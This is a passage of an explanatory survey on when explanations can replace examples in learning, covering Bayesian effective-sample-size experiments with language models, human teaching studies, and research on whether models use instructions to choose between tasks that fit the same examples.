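Six models worked on the same 200 tasks. Five ran both with and without reasoning, which means being allowed to write out steps before answering, and Claude Haiku 5.5 ran only with it. The table gives results for the most specific explanation, with a standard deviation of 10 and c = 36. The ESS is the median over prompts with one, two and four examples, and the error is the typical distance from the true mean with four examples.

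| Model | ESS without reasoning | ESS with reasoning | Error without reasoning | Error with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 34.6 | 34.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 18.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | undefined | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | undefined | 23.7 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | (not run) | 28 | (not run) | 10.1 |

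Without reasoning, no model got a third of the explanation's value, although the prompt contained the same information. With reasoning, four of the six made almost exactly the same predictions as the reference. The other two values are undefined because Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b stopped improving after about 32 examples, and no number of examples tested, up to 64, made them as accurate as the one-sentence explanation did.

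Reasoning did not always help enough. gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors, such as swapping the two precisions, in about 2 percent of its replies with an explanation. Olmo 3 7B Think, a small model that always reasons, averaged the examples well but often repeated the stated mean, and its ESS was only 6.2. The comparison between modes is cleanest for Opus 4.6, because its two runs differed only in the reasoning setting. The open-weight models' runs also differed in software or decoding.

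The models could have done well only because a more specific explanation also states a more accurate mean. To check, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate means but stated the standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. A Bayesian learner that believes the stated figure relies less on the explanation, and its ESS falls from 34.6 to 13.7. With reasoning, the ESS of GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B fell to between 11 and 14, so they were using the stated precision.

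Another test made one explanation in ten irrelevant. The prompt included this probability and the fact that, if the explanation was irrelevant, the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. Suppose the explanation gives a mean of 510 with a standard deviation of 10. If the first number is 548, the probability that the explanation is relevant rises from 90 percent to about 98 percent. If the first number is 700, it falls to about 29 percent. A learner that updates this probability gets an ESS of 5.0, while one that keeps it at 90 percent gets 0.3. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 reached 5.0, GPT-6 Sol reached 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 reached 3.2. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol reached about 1.

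Much of this success depended on the prompt specifying what is true if the explanation is wrong. Another version gave a 50 percent chance of error and said only that the mean was otherwise "unknown". Most of the models kept their trust in the explanation near 50 percent regardless of the numbers. That prompt doesn't determine how to update, so this isn't strictly a mistake. But when the prompt named the alternative, the share of GPT-6 Sol's replies within 2 of the Bayesian answer rose from 10 to 90 percent, and Opus 4.6's from 15 to 98 percent.

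Underusing explanations does limit the error that irrelevant ones cause. Six open-weight models without reasoning received irrelevant explanations that the prompt presented as certain. With four examples, their typical errors ranged from 35 to 64, compared with 124 for a Bayesian learner that treated the explanations as certain.

### Explanations in ordinary words

People seldom attach a standard deviation to their advice, and less formal wording changed the results. Nguyen and colleagues gave Haiku 5.5, with reasoning, phrases such as "about 510, give or take 60" and "510 ± 60", varying the numbers. If 60 is a standard deviation, the explanation should get a weight of 0.2 after four examples. Haiku gave it 0.72 with the first phrasing and 0.93 with the second, so it treated a rough figure as nearly certain. When the prompt called the figure "an earlier estimate" with "a standard error" of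 60, nearly all the replies that contained reasoning were close to the Bayesian answer. "Give or take" has no exact meaning, so no single weight is correct, but it is hard to think of a reading that would justify giving the four examples so little weight.

Their last experiment replaced the numbers with rules much like those of the message filter. Each message has six yes/no properties, and a company files it in folder A if two particular properties have the values its policy requires. A broad note names one of the two properties, which narrows the 60 possible policies to 20, and a specific note narrows them to two. An unreliable note is a specific note with a 50 percent chance of being irrelevant, and the prompt gives this probability.

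| Note | Sorted messages seen | Bayesian reference | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 or less |
| Broad | 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Specific | 0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Specific | 2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Unreliable | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Unreliable | 4 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

Both models in the table used reasoning, and the figures are ESS values. The broad note excludes two-thirds of the policies but doesn't help by itself, because for any message, a quarter of the 20 remaining policies choose folder A, the same share as among all 60. The note becomes useful only when the model can combine it with examples of sorted messages. These results are the clearest evidence that the pattern extends beyond regression and that models can apply it to explanations that state a rule in words. However, the prompt still gave the reliability as a number and listed every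 kind of policy the company might have.

### How far the figures carry

The figure of 106 comes from one statistical model and depends heavily on noise in the examples. Garg and colleagues trained their networks on functions with 20 weights and no noise. Without noise, 20 random examples determine the task exactly, so an explanation that leaves any uncertainty can replace fewer than 20 examples, however specific it is. An explanation can replace a hundred examples of a five-weight task only because noise makes each example a poor guide to the weights.

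The limit on how much a doubtful explanation can help applies beyond the regression model, though its exact value depends on that model. Whatever the shape of the two priors, the squared error before any examples is at least 1 − p times what it would be with no explanation, where 1 − p is the chance that the explanation is irrelevant. If that chance is 10 percent, at least a tenth of the original error remains.

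The model also treats an explanation as wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant. An outdated manual is usually right about most things and wrong about a few, so a learner would need to decide separately how much to trust each part. The model doesn't cover an explanation that names several candidate tasks either. Nguyen and colleagues suggest extensions for both cases.

Nobody can yet measure the specificity or reliability of ordinary prose directly, because a paragraph of instructions has no stated variance and its author seldom gives the odds that it applies. Its effective sample size can still be measured by comparing a model's error with and without the paragraph at various numbers of examples. But the result depends on how well that model learns from examples. In the filing experiment, the specific note with two sorted messages was worth 13.5 examples to GPT-6 Sol without reasoning and 11.4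 to the Bayesian reference. The note replaced more examples for GPT-6 Sol because the model learned so little from each one, and its loss with the note was still almost five times as high as the reference's, at 0.130 against 0.027.

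## When do people teach better by telling than by showing?

So far, explanations have been ready-made, and examples have been either random or chosen by an ideal teacher. Human teachers have to come up with both themselves. In experiments with pairs of people, explaining worked better than demonstrating when the rule was complicated, as long as both people could see the features the explanation named. Other experiments show that people often choose examples badly, so an explanation can replace more examples from a human teacher than from an ideal one.

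### A teaching game

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared telling with showing in an online game for two players. The screen had 20 objects, five in each corner, each worth +1 or −1 point. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a character and collect objects, but couldn't see their values. The teacher could see the values but only watched. Between rounds, some teachers typed messages to the learner, while others replayed the level as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object, which could be blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow.

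In the first experiment, 416 people (208 pairs) played with rules at three levels of *Boolean complexity*, which is the number of feature terms in the shortest formula for the rule. Learners in both groups did worse on more complex rules, but the drop was smaller when their teachers used words. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply roughly these advantages:

| Boolean complexity | A rule at this level: the good objects are... | Odds of a right answer with words, relative to demonstration |
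|---|---|---|
| 1 | pink ones | 1.2 times |
| 4 | solid pink ones and hollow blue ones | 2.3 times |
| 6 | blue ones except solid triangles, plus solid pink squares | 3.6 times |

Demonstrations usually fit several rules, and learners who watched them tended to settle on a simpler rule than the real one. For instance, someone whose teacher collects mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and all squares are bad. The evidence that these learners oversimplified more than those taught in words is weak (p = 0.045), partly because teachers who used words also struggled to convey the hardest rules.

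Most demonstrations also just showed the teacher playing well. In a follow-up experiment, 75 percent of them earned the highest possible score for the level. Teachers might have narrowed the gap by choosing objects that revealed more about the rule. Learners struggled to work out moderately complex rules from demonstrations, even though teachers found those rules easy to demonstrate.

### When the teacher can't see the features

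In the follow-up, 568 people (284 pairs) played with the two easier kinds of rule. Some teachers saw only where each object was and what it was worth, without its colour, shape or fill. Those who wrote messages couldn't mention pink triangles, so they described positions instead, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". On the harder of the two rules, their learners did much worse than learners whose teachers could see the features. On the easier one, they caught up by the end but scored less along the way than learners who watched demonstrations. Hiding the features made little difference to the demonstrations, because the best route through a level is the same whatever the objects look like.

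Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had found an even larger effect in *Show or Tell?*, an earlier version of the game with 164 pairs and objects worth between −10 and 10 points. These were the learners' average total scores:

| Teaching method | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the features didn't help.

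"The top 2 are negative" is an example put into words, since it gives the outputs for two particular inputs. It is useless on the next level, where the objects are in different places. A sentence can replace many examples only if it names something that recurs, such as a colour, and that both teacher and learner can identify.

Learners in these games couldn't reply to their teachers, which made the problem worse. A learner who could have asked "do you mean the pink ones?" might have supplied the missing word. Some skills are also hard to put into words even when people share a large vocabulary. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of dance and medical procedures still rely heavily on demonstration.

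### How many words is an example worth?

Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019), in *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, proposed that words set rough limits on a category and examples refine them. In their model, a teacher tries to convey category h in words, but the learner may pick up some other category k instead:

P(learner picks up k) ∝ e^(η·σ)

Here σ is the correlation between the labels that h and k give, and η is the "verbal effort" put into the explanation. Suppose η = 5. If a rival category depends on a different feature, σ may be 0, and the learner is then about 148 times as likely to pick the right category as the rival. If the rival differs only in its exact cut-off, σ may be 0.9, and the learner is only 1.6 times as likely to pick the right category. For examples, the model uses the equations for teachers and learners who reason about each other. In one simulation, students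 reached 53 percent accuracy with words alone, 76 percent with examples alone, and the maximum accuracy with both.

For the experiment, teachers learned to sort drawings of fish into two types by features such as how wide the mouth was open. Each of the 101 teachers in the final sample then prepared three lessons for other people, with instructions to be concise:

| Lesson | Average number of words | Average number of examples |
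|---|---|---|
| Words only | 34.86 | (none) |
| Examples only | (none) | 4.86 |
| Both | 28.37 | 4.28 |

Dividing 34.86 by 4.86 gives the 7.17 words of the title. This figure compares the sizes of two complete lessons that worked about equally well, rather than measuring how many words one more example saves. If each example saved 7.17 words, the 4.28 examples in the mixed lessons would have replaced about 31 words, but teachers left out only six or seven, or about 1.5 per example. They seem to have used words and examples for different purposes.

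The number of words an example is worth also depends on the rule. Moskvichev (2022), in *Language-Based Learning*, reanalysed the data using medians, got 8 words per example, and called the conversion crude. Teachers typically gave four examples whether the rule used one feature or two, but they wrote 23 words for one feature and 42.5 for two. An example was therefore worth about 6 words for one-feature rules and 11 for two-feature rules. The experiment also did not establish that any of these lessons was as short as possible.

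Teachers adapted their lessons much as the model predicts. They gave about 20 percent more examples for each extra feature that varied between the drawings, but the amount they wrote did not detectably change. When the two types were easy to confuse, for instance because their mouths were almost equally wide, teachers wrote about 25 percent more, with no detectable change in the number of examples.

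The students' results support the model less strongly. When teachers could give as much material as they liked, Moskvichev found no sign that extra features or confusable drawings hurt one method more than the other. Students who got both words and examples did best, though they also had more material to learn from.

A difference appeared only when teachers were limited to ten words or two examples. This limit restricted explanations more than examples, because even in the easiest lessons of the earlier experiments, teachers typically wrote more than 21 words but gave only two examples. Most of the 291 students either grasped the rule or guessed. When more features varied, total failure seemed more common among students who saw examples, but not clearly among those who read explanations. The evidence is borderline, and the ranges of uncertainty for the two methods overlap widely. *Sharing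 visual teaching categories through language* (2023), a Santa Fe Institute summary of the published paper, also describes words as more reliable when teachers can communicate only a little. Examples had no advantage in teaching fine distinctions, although the model predicts one.

One teacher wrote, "Type A fish have no tail. Type B have tails." These ten words direct the student to the tail, however many other features vary. To do the same with two drawings, the teacher has to choose a pair that differs only in the tail.

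### Starting with clear cases

In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu tested how well people choose examples when the best choice is obvious in theory. Each of 31 participants arranged photos of everyday objects along a ruler by how easy the objects would be to pick up with one hand, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then taught a robot the difference by holding up photos, and were told to use as few as they felt necessary. A learner that knows the order of the photos needs to see only the two closest to the cut-off, one on each side.

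Participants used about eight photos on average and as many as 15. Nobody began near the cut-off, and twenty began with the most graspable object. Roughly half started with a clear case of each kind and worked towards the cut-off, while nearly all the others worked along the ruler from one end. Three participants, all in the group that could talk freely, showed only graspable objects and told the robot why it could grasp each one. Khan and colleagues suspect that these three saw no need for counterexamples because they had explained the rule.

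Starting with clear cases is sensible if the robot might be paying attention to something else, such as colour. Suppose graspability runs from 0 to 1 with the cut-off at ½, and the teacher shows a graspable object at a and an ungraspable one at b. Let c be the total difference between the two objects on all irrelevant features. If the learner picks at random among the single-feature rules that fit, its expected error is

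((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

If two objects differ only in graspability (c = 0), a pair very close to the cut-off leaves the learner with almost no error, while a pair at the extremes leaves 25 percent. When c = 1, about the average for three irrelevant features, the pair at the extremes leaves 37.5 percent error, but the pair near the cut-off leaves 50 percent, no better than guessing. The objects near the cut-off hardly differ in graspability, so the learner will almost certainly attribute the labels to some other difference. Telling the learner that only graspability matters would make the two-photo lesson work.

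Teachers also prefer easy examples when they teach things other than cut-offs. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* reports an experiment with 151 participants in which people who taught patterns by making necklaces made simpler necklaces than they would have by choosing at random.

### Giving teachers instructions

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) made the teacher's job easier in some ways. People taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face by choosing the values of up to 16 yes/no features. An "angry face", for example, needs raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. The interface highlighted the features that mattered and labelled every example correctly, and people could earn a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples. As with the message filter, the shortest lesson for a rule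 with r relevant features usually takes r + 2 examples, so an angry face takes four.

Only 17 of 80 teachers gave examples that identified the type of face, and only one did so with the fewest examples possible. After as many examples as the shortest lesson requires, the teachers' robots classified an average of 39 percent of faces correctly. They started at zero because a robot answered "not sure" unless every rule that still fit the examples agreed. Teachers commonly changed the irrelevant features one at a time. This might help a human learner follow, but for an angry face with 16 features it uses 14 examples when one would be enough.

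Another 80 teachers received step-by-step instructions to show one angry face, then another with every irrelevant feature switched, and then faces that each had one relevant feature wrong. This time, 41 teachers fully specified the type of face, 17 of them with the minimum number of faces, and average accuracy at the same point rose to 82 percent. Those who had trouble often lost track of which features they had already changed.

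Looser advice also helped, though less. Teachers were told to make the angry faces as different from one another as possible and the other faces almost angry, but not how many to show or when to stop. Similar advice led to better early examples when people taught a program to recognise photos of polar bears or a hand-drawn letter alpha. Such instructions depend on how the learner works, not on the concept being taught, so a designer needs to write them only once for each kind of learner.

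### Too little information in too many examples

Programming by example relies on ordinary users to choose good examples. In Microsoft Excel, a user can type "A.M. Turing" next to "Alan Mathison Turing" and let the software infer a program that shortens other names. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, tested this assumption with 39 people, 25 of whom had a background in computer science. For each of six tasks, participants read a one-sentence description and were asked to give as few examples as they thought necessary, up to ten. The researchers then trained five program-writing systems on each person's examples and counted only the best score, where guessing would get 50 percent.

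| Task | Average accuracy, no computer science | Average accuracy, computer science |
|---|---|---|
| return the last number in a list | 89% | 93% |
| count the numbers | 100% | 94% |
| add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| return the largest number | 96% | 79% |
| remove the first k numbers | 92% | 66% |
| check whether the list is in ascending order | 85% | 74% |

Differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. For each task, an expert who knew how the systems worked had written a set of examples that enabled at least one system to reach 100 percent.

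The participants generally gave more examples than the expert. For the task of finding the largest number, they averaged nearly seven and the expert used three. But their lists were mostly short, with small numbers in tidy patterns. One person taught ascending order with the lists [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] and the reverse of each. From these, a system learned the rule that a list is in order if its second number is at least as large as its first. The list [1, 2, 5, 4, 3], marked "not in order", would have ruled that out. Some participants also misread a task or made mistakes, but most of the averages were still below 100 percent without those examples.

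Random examples did as well as the participants' own or better. After two examples, systems trained on random lists were significantly more accurate than those trained on lists from either group. With all ten examples, the computer scientists' lists still did worse than random lists of similar length, so length alone can't explain the gap. The lack of variety in the numbers probably contributed.

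Participants got no feedback, and the instructions told them only that they were teaching "a computer". Only one of the five systems was a language model, and it was a small one from 2024. A stronger model might guess the right program from the same lists, since people often want to know whether a list is in order and rarely care only about its first two numbers.

### What this means for the bounds

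The theoretical minimums are for an ideal teacher, and few of the people who taught without instructions came close to that ideal. People will therefore need to give more examples than the minimums, and for some people even ten may not be enough.

An explanation should be compared with the examples its author would have given. Many people who could write "go by the sender, not the link" would not think of the one counterexample that conveys the same rule. Participants in the programming study read a one-sentence description of each task, but their examples left out much of that information.

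Learners can also take over the part that people find hard. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the teacher show just the first two angry faces, which differ in every irrelevant feature. The robot would then change one feature at a time and ask whether the face is still angry. They could still finish in the minimum number of examples, and the teacher wouldn't have to remember which features they had already covered.

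## Do language models use an explanation to choose between tasks that fit the same examples?

A language model can pick up a task from an explanation, examples or both in its prompt, with no change to its weights. When the model does the task well, it is often unclear which part of the prompt it used. The examples alone may have been enough, or the model may have guessed the task from the format. A test that isolates the explanation's effect needs examples that fit at least two tasks and an explanation that fits only one of them. The first experiments on prompts did not have this design, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

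### An early dispute

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, estimate that a prompt is worth hundreds of examples for most tasks and thousands for one. They trained roberta-large, a 355-million-parameter model, to classify text, which changed the model's weights. One version of the model got a new output layer, which had to learn from scratch what each class meant. The other read each text inside a prompt with a blank, such as a passage followed by a question about it, and learned to fill the blank with a word like "yes" or "no". Le Scao and Rush calculated how many more examples the version without a prompt needed to reach the same accuracy, averaged over the accuracy levels that both versions reached. They then repeated the comparison with random first names in place of the answer words.

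| Task | Examples saved with ordinary answer words | Examples saved with random names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 752 | 453 |
| RTE: the same question as MNLI, with far less data | 282 | −122 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | −424 | −70 |

Switching to meaningless answers preserved nearly all the saving in examples on MNLI but eliminated it on RTE. Rewording the prompt usually mattered less than chance differences between training runs. So most of the saving of 3,506 examples seems to come from using a format that suits a model trained to predict words, and little from describing the task.

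In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested what happens when the description of a task is wrong. They wrote more than 30 prompts for tasks like RTE. Some contained the right question, such as whether the first sentence justifies the second. Others contained a misleading question, such as whether the second sentence was a paraphrase or whether the text was sports news, or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. Models trained on a few examples learned as fast with an irrelevant remark as with the right question. GPT-3, with fixed weights and 16 examples in its prompt, did about equally well with every kind of text and failed only when there was no text besides the two sentences. Misleading questions slowed several of the other models, but no kind of misleading question slowed all of them.

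The answer words mattered more than the question. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered one model's median accuracy by 22 points. Another model learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from the right question with the answers "cat" and "dog".

The two papers can both be right because they made different comparisons. Le Scao and Rush compared having a prompt with having none. Webson and Pavlick compared one prompt with another, and they too found that leaving out the text was usually much worse. In their tests with examples, the examples also mostly determined the task without the instruction. In 30 training examples they checked by hand, the second sentence followed from the first in 17, but only one pair was a paraphrase. A model that took the paraphrase question literally would have contradicted roughly 16 of the 30 labels, so ignoring the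 question fit the examples better.

That does not explain the results without examples. T0++, a model trained on hundreds of written prompts, scored 78 percent on RTE when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, as high as it scored with one of the proper questions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that took the question literally would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7 percent. Webson and Pavlick took this as a reason to doubt that models understand instructions as people do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) notes that this argument assumes people would do much worse with misleading instructions. People who see two sentences and an odd question might also guess what the questioner wants.

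### When examples outweigh an instruction

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse how many examples it takes to overcome an instruction that a model has never seen paired with the intended task. For instance, a speaker of Indian English may write "please revert" to ask for a reply, while a model that has read a lot of code associates "revert" with undoing something. Under their assumptions, once the number of examples N is large enough, the model's predicted probabilities differ from the right ones by at most

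βe^(−αN) + ε

The strange instruction and the model's prior affect only β, which does not grow with N. The rate α depends on how well the examples distinguish the intended task from its closest alternative. The gap between the real model and the idealised one in the proof is ε, and the theory does not guarantee that it is small for an unfamiliar instruction.

Suppose a prompt for the message filter wrongly names the link rule instead of the sender rule, and the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the link rule. Suppose also that 90 percent of the labels are right. Each correctly labelled message on which the two rules disagree multiplies the odds in favour of the sender rule by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so four of them outweigh the instruction (9⁴ = 6,561). Because some labels are wrong, it takes an average of five messages on which the rules disagree. The rules disagree on one in a hundred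 of last month's messages, so the model would need about 500 of them.

In this theory, repeating the same strange instruction before every example has the same effect as giving it once, because the copies count as one piece of evidence. But if every example has a different strange label, the misleading evidence can grow with the number of examples, and the model may never identify the right task.

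The theorem also assumes that any two tasks produce statistically different examples. If every example fits both the intended task and a rival, α is zero, and the model's choice depends on the explanation and on its existing bias toward either task. A test of explanations should use examples that fit both tasks.

### Two features in every sentence

Tamkin and colleagues built such a test, called AmbiBench, in 2022. Its six tasks come in three pairs, and every sentence has one feature from each task in a pair. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The model has to answer X or Y depending on one of the two features.

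In the main test of instructions, the prompt contained one sentence marked X and one marked Y, and either feature could explain the labels. An informative instruction named the feature that mattered, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal". In the other condition, the words "category withheld" replaced the feature. The examples, answer letters and format were the same in both conditions, so any gain in accuracy had to come from naming the feature.

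When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50 percent, as they should. On one task, though, people always guessed that the word "not" was what mattered. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's two largest models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. All the others did poorly, including smaller models with the same kind of training and a model with 175 billion parameters that lacked it. Doing well seems to have required both large size and training with human feedback.

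Tamkin and colleagues also gave people and models up to twenty examples without naming the feature. They compared the results with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until the examples rule out one of the features and makes no mistakes after that. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has a 50 percent chance of ruling one out, so five examples do so about 94 percent of the time. text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the people, who may have lost concentration over twenty sentences, but every model did much worse than the ideal learner.

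The standard version of the 175-billion-parameter model, davinci, improved greatly after extra training on only 272 prompts from four of the tasks. Each prompt contained four to twenty labelled sentences in which both features varied. On the two remaining tasks, the model then matched text-davinci-002 overall and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples. Training on prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. Those prompts had the same format and kind of sentences, so the model had learned to work out which of two features matters from the prompts in which both varied.

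### When the model already has a favourite

In AmbiBench, models seldom had a strong bias towards one feature in a pair. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary datasets, where models often do have such a bias. A prompt might contain eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The labels could depend on either sentiment or topic, and the model's label for a positive restaurant review shows which one it is using. The models were strongly biased towards sentiment over almost any alternative, including length and punctuation.

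Si and colleagues then tried several ways to steer the models towards the less obvious feature. The figures below give the share of test cases in which the model followed the intended feature, averaged over datasets and features. A share of 50 percent means no preference.

| What the prompt contained | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples that fit both features | 46.9% | 30.5% |
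| the same, with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| the same, with an instruction that names the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| the same, with a reason after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| some examples that fit only the intended feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction moved text-davinci-002 24 points toward the intended feature but had almost no effect on davinci, which had no special training in following instructions. Adding a reason after each example, such as a note that the review ends with an exclamation mark, moved text-davinci-002 further than using examples that contradicted the rival feature. But with every method, both models followed the intended feature less than two-thirds of the time. text-davinci-002 kept sorting reviews by sentiment even when an instruction or unambiguous examples pointed to punctuation.

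The ideal learner from AmbiBench would have ruled out the rival task after one example that contradicted it, but these models had a strong preference that neither sentences nor examples changed much.

### Newer models

All these models are long superseded, and later tests have had better results. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports an experiment in which Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. Some verbs, such as "put", are the same in both tenses, so an example with one of them also fits the simpler task of copying the word. The model was still 95 percent accurate when seven of the ten examples used such verbs, so three clear examples were enough to keep it from just copying.

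The researchers also removed connections inside the model to see how it did this. When each example could influence the answer only on its own, the model could not resolve the conflict between the two kinds of example. Restoring links between neighbouring examples raised accuracy to only 68 percent. The model seems to use the clear examples to interpret the ambiguous ones before it combines them all.

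When every example fits two tasks, a model may choose the same task every time. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), the examples turned the list [2, 5] into 2 and [4, 3] into 4, which fits both "take the first number" and "take the even number". The model never took the even number, which was the intended task. This is not really an error, because nothing in the ambiguous prompt favours even numbers. When the second example was [3, 4] → 4 instead, accuracy was 94 percent. Adding one sentence of explanation could presumably change the result as much as changing that example did.

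The closest test of how current models combine an explanation with examples is the filing experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which two models came close to a Bayesian learner. The prompt listed the possible policies, so the models did not have to overcome a default preference for a different one.

### Listing the possible tasks

An explanation can also list every possible task (the hypothesis class) without saying which one is intended, as in "the filter uses one of these eight rules". *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) studied this kind of explanation in small models trained from scratch. Each prompt began with a table that gave every possible rule's output for every input and assigned each rule an arbitrary letter. Some labelled inputs followed. The model had to predict the label of each new input and finally give the letter of the right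 rule.

After three randomly chosen examples, a Transformer given a table of possible rules predicted the next label with about 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 80 percent for one without the table. The table did not indicate which rule was right. Both models had the same kind of examples, so the difference measures how much knowing the possible rules improves accuracy.

In a separate test, the examples formed a smallest teaching set for the right rule. The model picked the right letter almost every time, even for tables it had not seen in training. When the rules were new as well, accuracy fell to between 80 and 90 percent. The accuracy of a program that checked each row of the table against the examples would not have fallen, so the model had learned something less general than that procedure. Two older types of network, LSTM and GRU, scored about one in eight, the same as guessing.

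The benefit also depended on how varied the training was. Lin and colleagues increased the number of different rules in training from 8 to 32 and tested the model on unfamiliar rules after ten examples. Accuracy rose from 80 to about 99 percent with the table but only to 90 percent without it. The table didn't help with unfamiliar rules when the model had trained on only 8, so a model apparently needs varied training to learn to use this kind of explanation. These were toy models with at most a few dozen rules, and people seldom list every possibility when they give instructions.

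### Explaining how an example applies

Even a good example helps only if the learner sees its connection to the new case. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, tested whether a sentence about the connection helps. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, one solved programming problem and then asked it to solve another. Some of the new problems had the same solution and test cases as the solved one but a different story. In one, a girl crossing a maze whose cells turn to lava became a trolley on two railway lines whose segments close for maintenance.

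The prompt then included a hint about how the two problems were related. For the railway problem, the hint was that the solution logic was identical and only the description differed. In another condition, the prompt gave the solution in pseudocode as well as in code, which makes the method easier to see. The table shows how often the model's program passed all the tests.

| New problem | No example | Code | Code and hint | Code and pseudocode | All three |
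|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same problem | 26.0% | 66.4% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 70.9% |
| the same, in another programming language | 24.0% | 56.6% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| the same, with a different story | 29.0% | 64.4% | 71.7% | 71.1% | 80.1% |
| a different problem of the same general type | 22.5% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| an unrelated problem | 19.0% | 11.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

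The hint made little difference when the two problems were identical, since the model could recognise the match without it. When the stories differed, the hint added about 7 points, the pseudocode added about 7, and the two together added almost 16. So the hint must have helped with something the pseudocode did not, most likely recognising that the old method applied.

Hints did not make unsuitable examples useful. When the example was a different problem of the same type, a true but vague hint that the approach was similar left the success rate at about half of what the model achieved with no example. When the example was an unrelated problem, the model was told so but still did worse than with no example.

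Unlike in AmbiBench, the text of each programming problem in this experiment already specifies the task completely, and the hint explains only what to take from the example. The model is also small, and larger ones may not need much help to recognise a familiar problem in a new story or ignore a useless example.

### Adding examples to stated knowledge

In *TeachBench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had one language model teach another and found that adding examples to a good explanation does not always help. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was tested on 166 mathematics questions based on China's university entrance exam. The teacher never saw the questions. It received a list of the relevant points from the syllabus and taught them in a conversation of up to 30 turns. The student then answered the questions with the conversation still in its prompt.

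Without help, the student got 60.5 percent right. Listing the syllabus points in its prompt added 4.4 points. A conversation with a teacher model raised the gain to 7.1 points with GPT-5, 7.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1 with Claude 4 Opus. When Li and colleagues gave the same teachers three example problems with solutions for each syllabus point, the gains fell to 4.1, 3.3 and 2.7 points, slightly less than the gain from the list alone.

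The transcripts suggest a reason. Teachers with example problems tended to set them as exercises and correct the student's mistakes one by one, and spent less time on the general ideas. The student got feedback on problems that were not in the test.

The result is about how these models teach. It does not show that examples are bad for a learner, because only the teacher received the example problems, and the student saw them only if the teacher brought them up. Teachers without example problems could also make up simple ones, so both conditions probably mixed explanations with examples. Li and colleagues tried only one set of instructions for the teachers and had no human teachers for comparison.

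Stated knowledge did not always help either. In physics, listing the syllabus points lowered the student's score by 5.2 points, and a conversation with GPT-5 still left it 3.1 points below where it started. Chemistry showed similar losses, while GPT-5's teaching added 4.9 points in history. Li and colleagues suggest that physics and chemistry questions often describe a complicated situation, and the student has to work out which knowledge applies. A correct syllabus could not have lowered the student's score if the student had used it only to rule out wrong answers, so the extra text must have changed how it approached the questions.

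## Does training on reasons change what a model learns from good behaviour?

An explanation in a prompt works only while the prompt is there. Developers who want a model to behave well in situations nobody has listed have to train the lesson into its weights, usually with examples of good behaviour. But the same examples can teach different lessons. A model that always declines bribes in training may have learned to be honest, or only to recognise bribes. Several groups have tested whether adding reasons or descriptions to the training data changes which lesson a model learns.

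### Agents that learned to predict explanations

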